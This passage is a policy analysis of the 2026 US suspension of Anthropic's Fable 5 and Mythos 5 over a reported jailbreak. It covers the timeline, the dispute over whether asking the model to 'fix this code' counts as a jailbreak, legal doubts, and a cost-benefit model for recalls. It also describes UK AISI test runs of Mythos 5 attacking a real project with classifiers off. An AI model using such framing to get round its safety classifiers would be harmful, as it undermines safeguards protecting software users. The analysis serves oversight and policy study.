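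The word "imminent" matters even more, because a government would struggle to persuade a court that a rare catastrophe was imminent. Yet in the earlier example, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of such a catastrophe was enough to outweigh all the model's benefits. Amodei's November proposals went further, as they would let the government block risky training. Still, a court hearing would give a developer notice, reasons and a chance to reply, and Anthropic had complained in June of getting too little of these.

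### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing the threat.

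On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that the new models could be jailbroken. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today.

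Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the company had to cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

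#### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic described the reported method as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz summarised it as "fix this code" and concluded that there was no jailbreak. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same work.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a randomly selected reviewer. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

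The government's account is harder to check. Fortune (2026) reported that officials insisted the bypass had unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix it, and the White House described export controls as a last resort after hours of persuasion. Anthropic's side denied refusing. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a single unnamed source for another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company.

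Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the fullest on-the-record account in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler told a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that does such work. Other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive, and Kessler said they were not required to.

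The government may have had classified evidence that settled the matter, but the public evidence points the other way. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose reported failure had led to the shutdown. However, only Anthropic has reported their opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness.

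#### The return

The Commerce Department then led technical talks between officials and Anthropic. The NSA and the Treasury also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June, the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Also on 26 June, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first.

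The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 days offline, with the classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop Amazon's method. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls, and that it did not define what would lead it to do so or offer a hearing or an appeal.

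Lawyers doubted that the department had the power it used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the action unprecedented and cites three earlier official opinions, widely relied on in the industry, that using software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues similarly that a user sees the model's answers but never its weights. The government could reply that distillation lets rivals copy much of a model's ability without its weights. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

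Whatever the courts decide, developers now have a strong reason to take part in the voluntary review, though they can legally decline. Kessler told the committee that developers now know the department has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the executive order. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

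### What evidence should justify a recall

While Fable 5 was offline, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would restore access.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should never be enough to justify a recall, because every developer's models have them and applying that rule consistently would halt all new releases. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that perfect resistance is unattainable. This is enough reason to reject a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, but it doesn't show how much evidence of a serious jailbreak should be required.

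In the invented example, the new model's benefit exceeds the old one's by $393,100 a day, or about $143 million a year. Its expected misuse harm is $50 million a year when safeguards fail 10% of the time. By this rough estimate, suspending the new model is worthwhile only if its misuse harm rises above about $144 million a year, which is the lost benefit plus the $500,000 of misuse harm expected from the old model. A narrow jailbreak that raises the failure rate to 12% would bring the harm to $60 million, so the model should stay available while the developer fixes it. A universal jailbreak that every attacker could use would bring the harm to $500 million, which is enough to justify suspension.

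If nobody yet knows whether the jailbreak is universal, suspension is worthwhile when the chance that it is exceeds about 19%. This threshold drops to about 6% if a universal jailbreak would also create a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A government can therefore act without proof, but it needs a reason to think that a universal jailbreak is reasonably likely, and one demonstration of ordinary bug-fixing is very weak evidence of that.

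The length of a suspension should depend on how quickly someone can find out more. In the example, three days offline cost about $1.2 million and 18 days cost about $7.1 million. On the day of the directive, Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws. Government testers could have checked that claim within days by giving those models the same code. If they had confirmed it, the case for continuing the suspension would have depended on other evidence. Testing other companies' models is appropriate here because a recall prevents harm only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

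A narrower measure might also have been enough. Fable 5 could already pass risky requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent more security-related work there while the two sides tested the method. This would have inconvenienced programmers, because a large share of their everyday requests look like requests to fix code, but everyone else could still have used the model.

Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down even though there was no jailbreak. There is a reasonable case for this, because a developer that pauses for a few days when officials are alarmed keeps some control over the terms and loses much less than it would in an 18-day shutdown. But any rival could then cause a pause by making a phone call. A developer could limit that risk by publishing in advance what kind of report would make it suspend a model and how quickly it would test the report.

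Neither Anthropic nor the government had such a rule in June. Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, but it began drafting a shared scale for their severity only after the government had acted in response to one. The government's framework for reviewing models was not due until August.

The 18 days of review also focused on whether users could get past the safeguards. On 25 July, less than four weeks after the controls ended, UK AISI began the test runs in which Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project. The runs involved no jailbreak, and the new classifier could not have helped because UK AISI had switched the classifiers off. A review that starts from a reported flaw can show whether the developer has fixed that flaw. Before treating the result as approval of the whole model, officials would also need to know how the model behaves when nobody is trying to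 misuse it.
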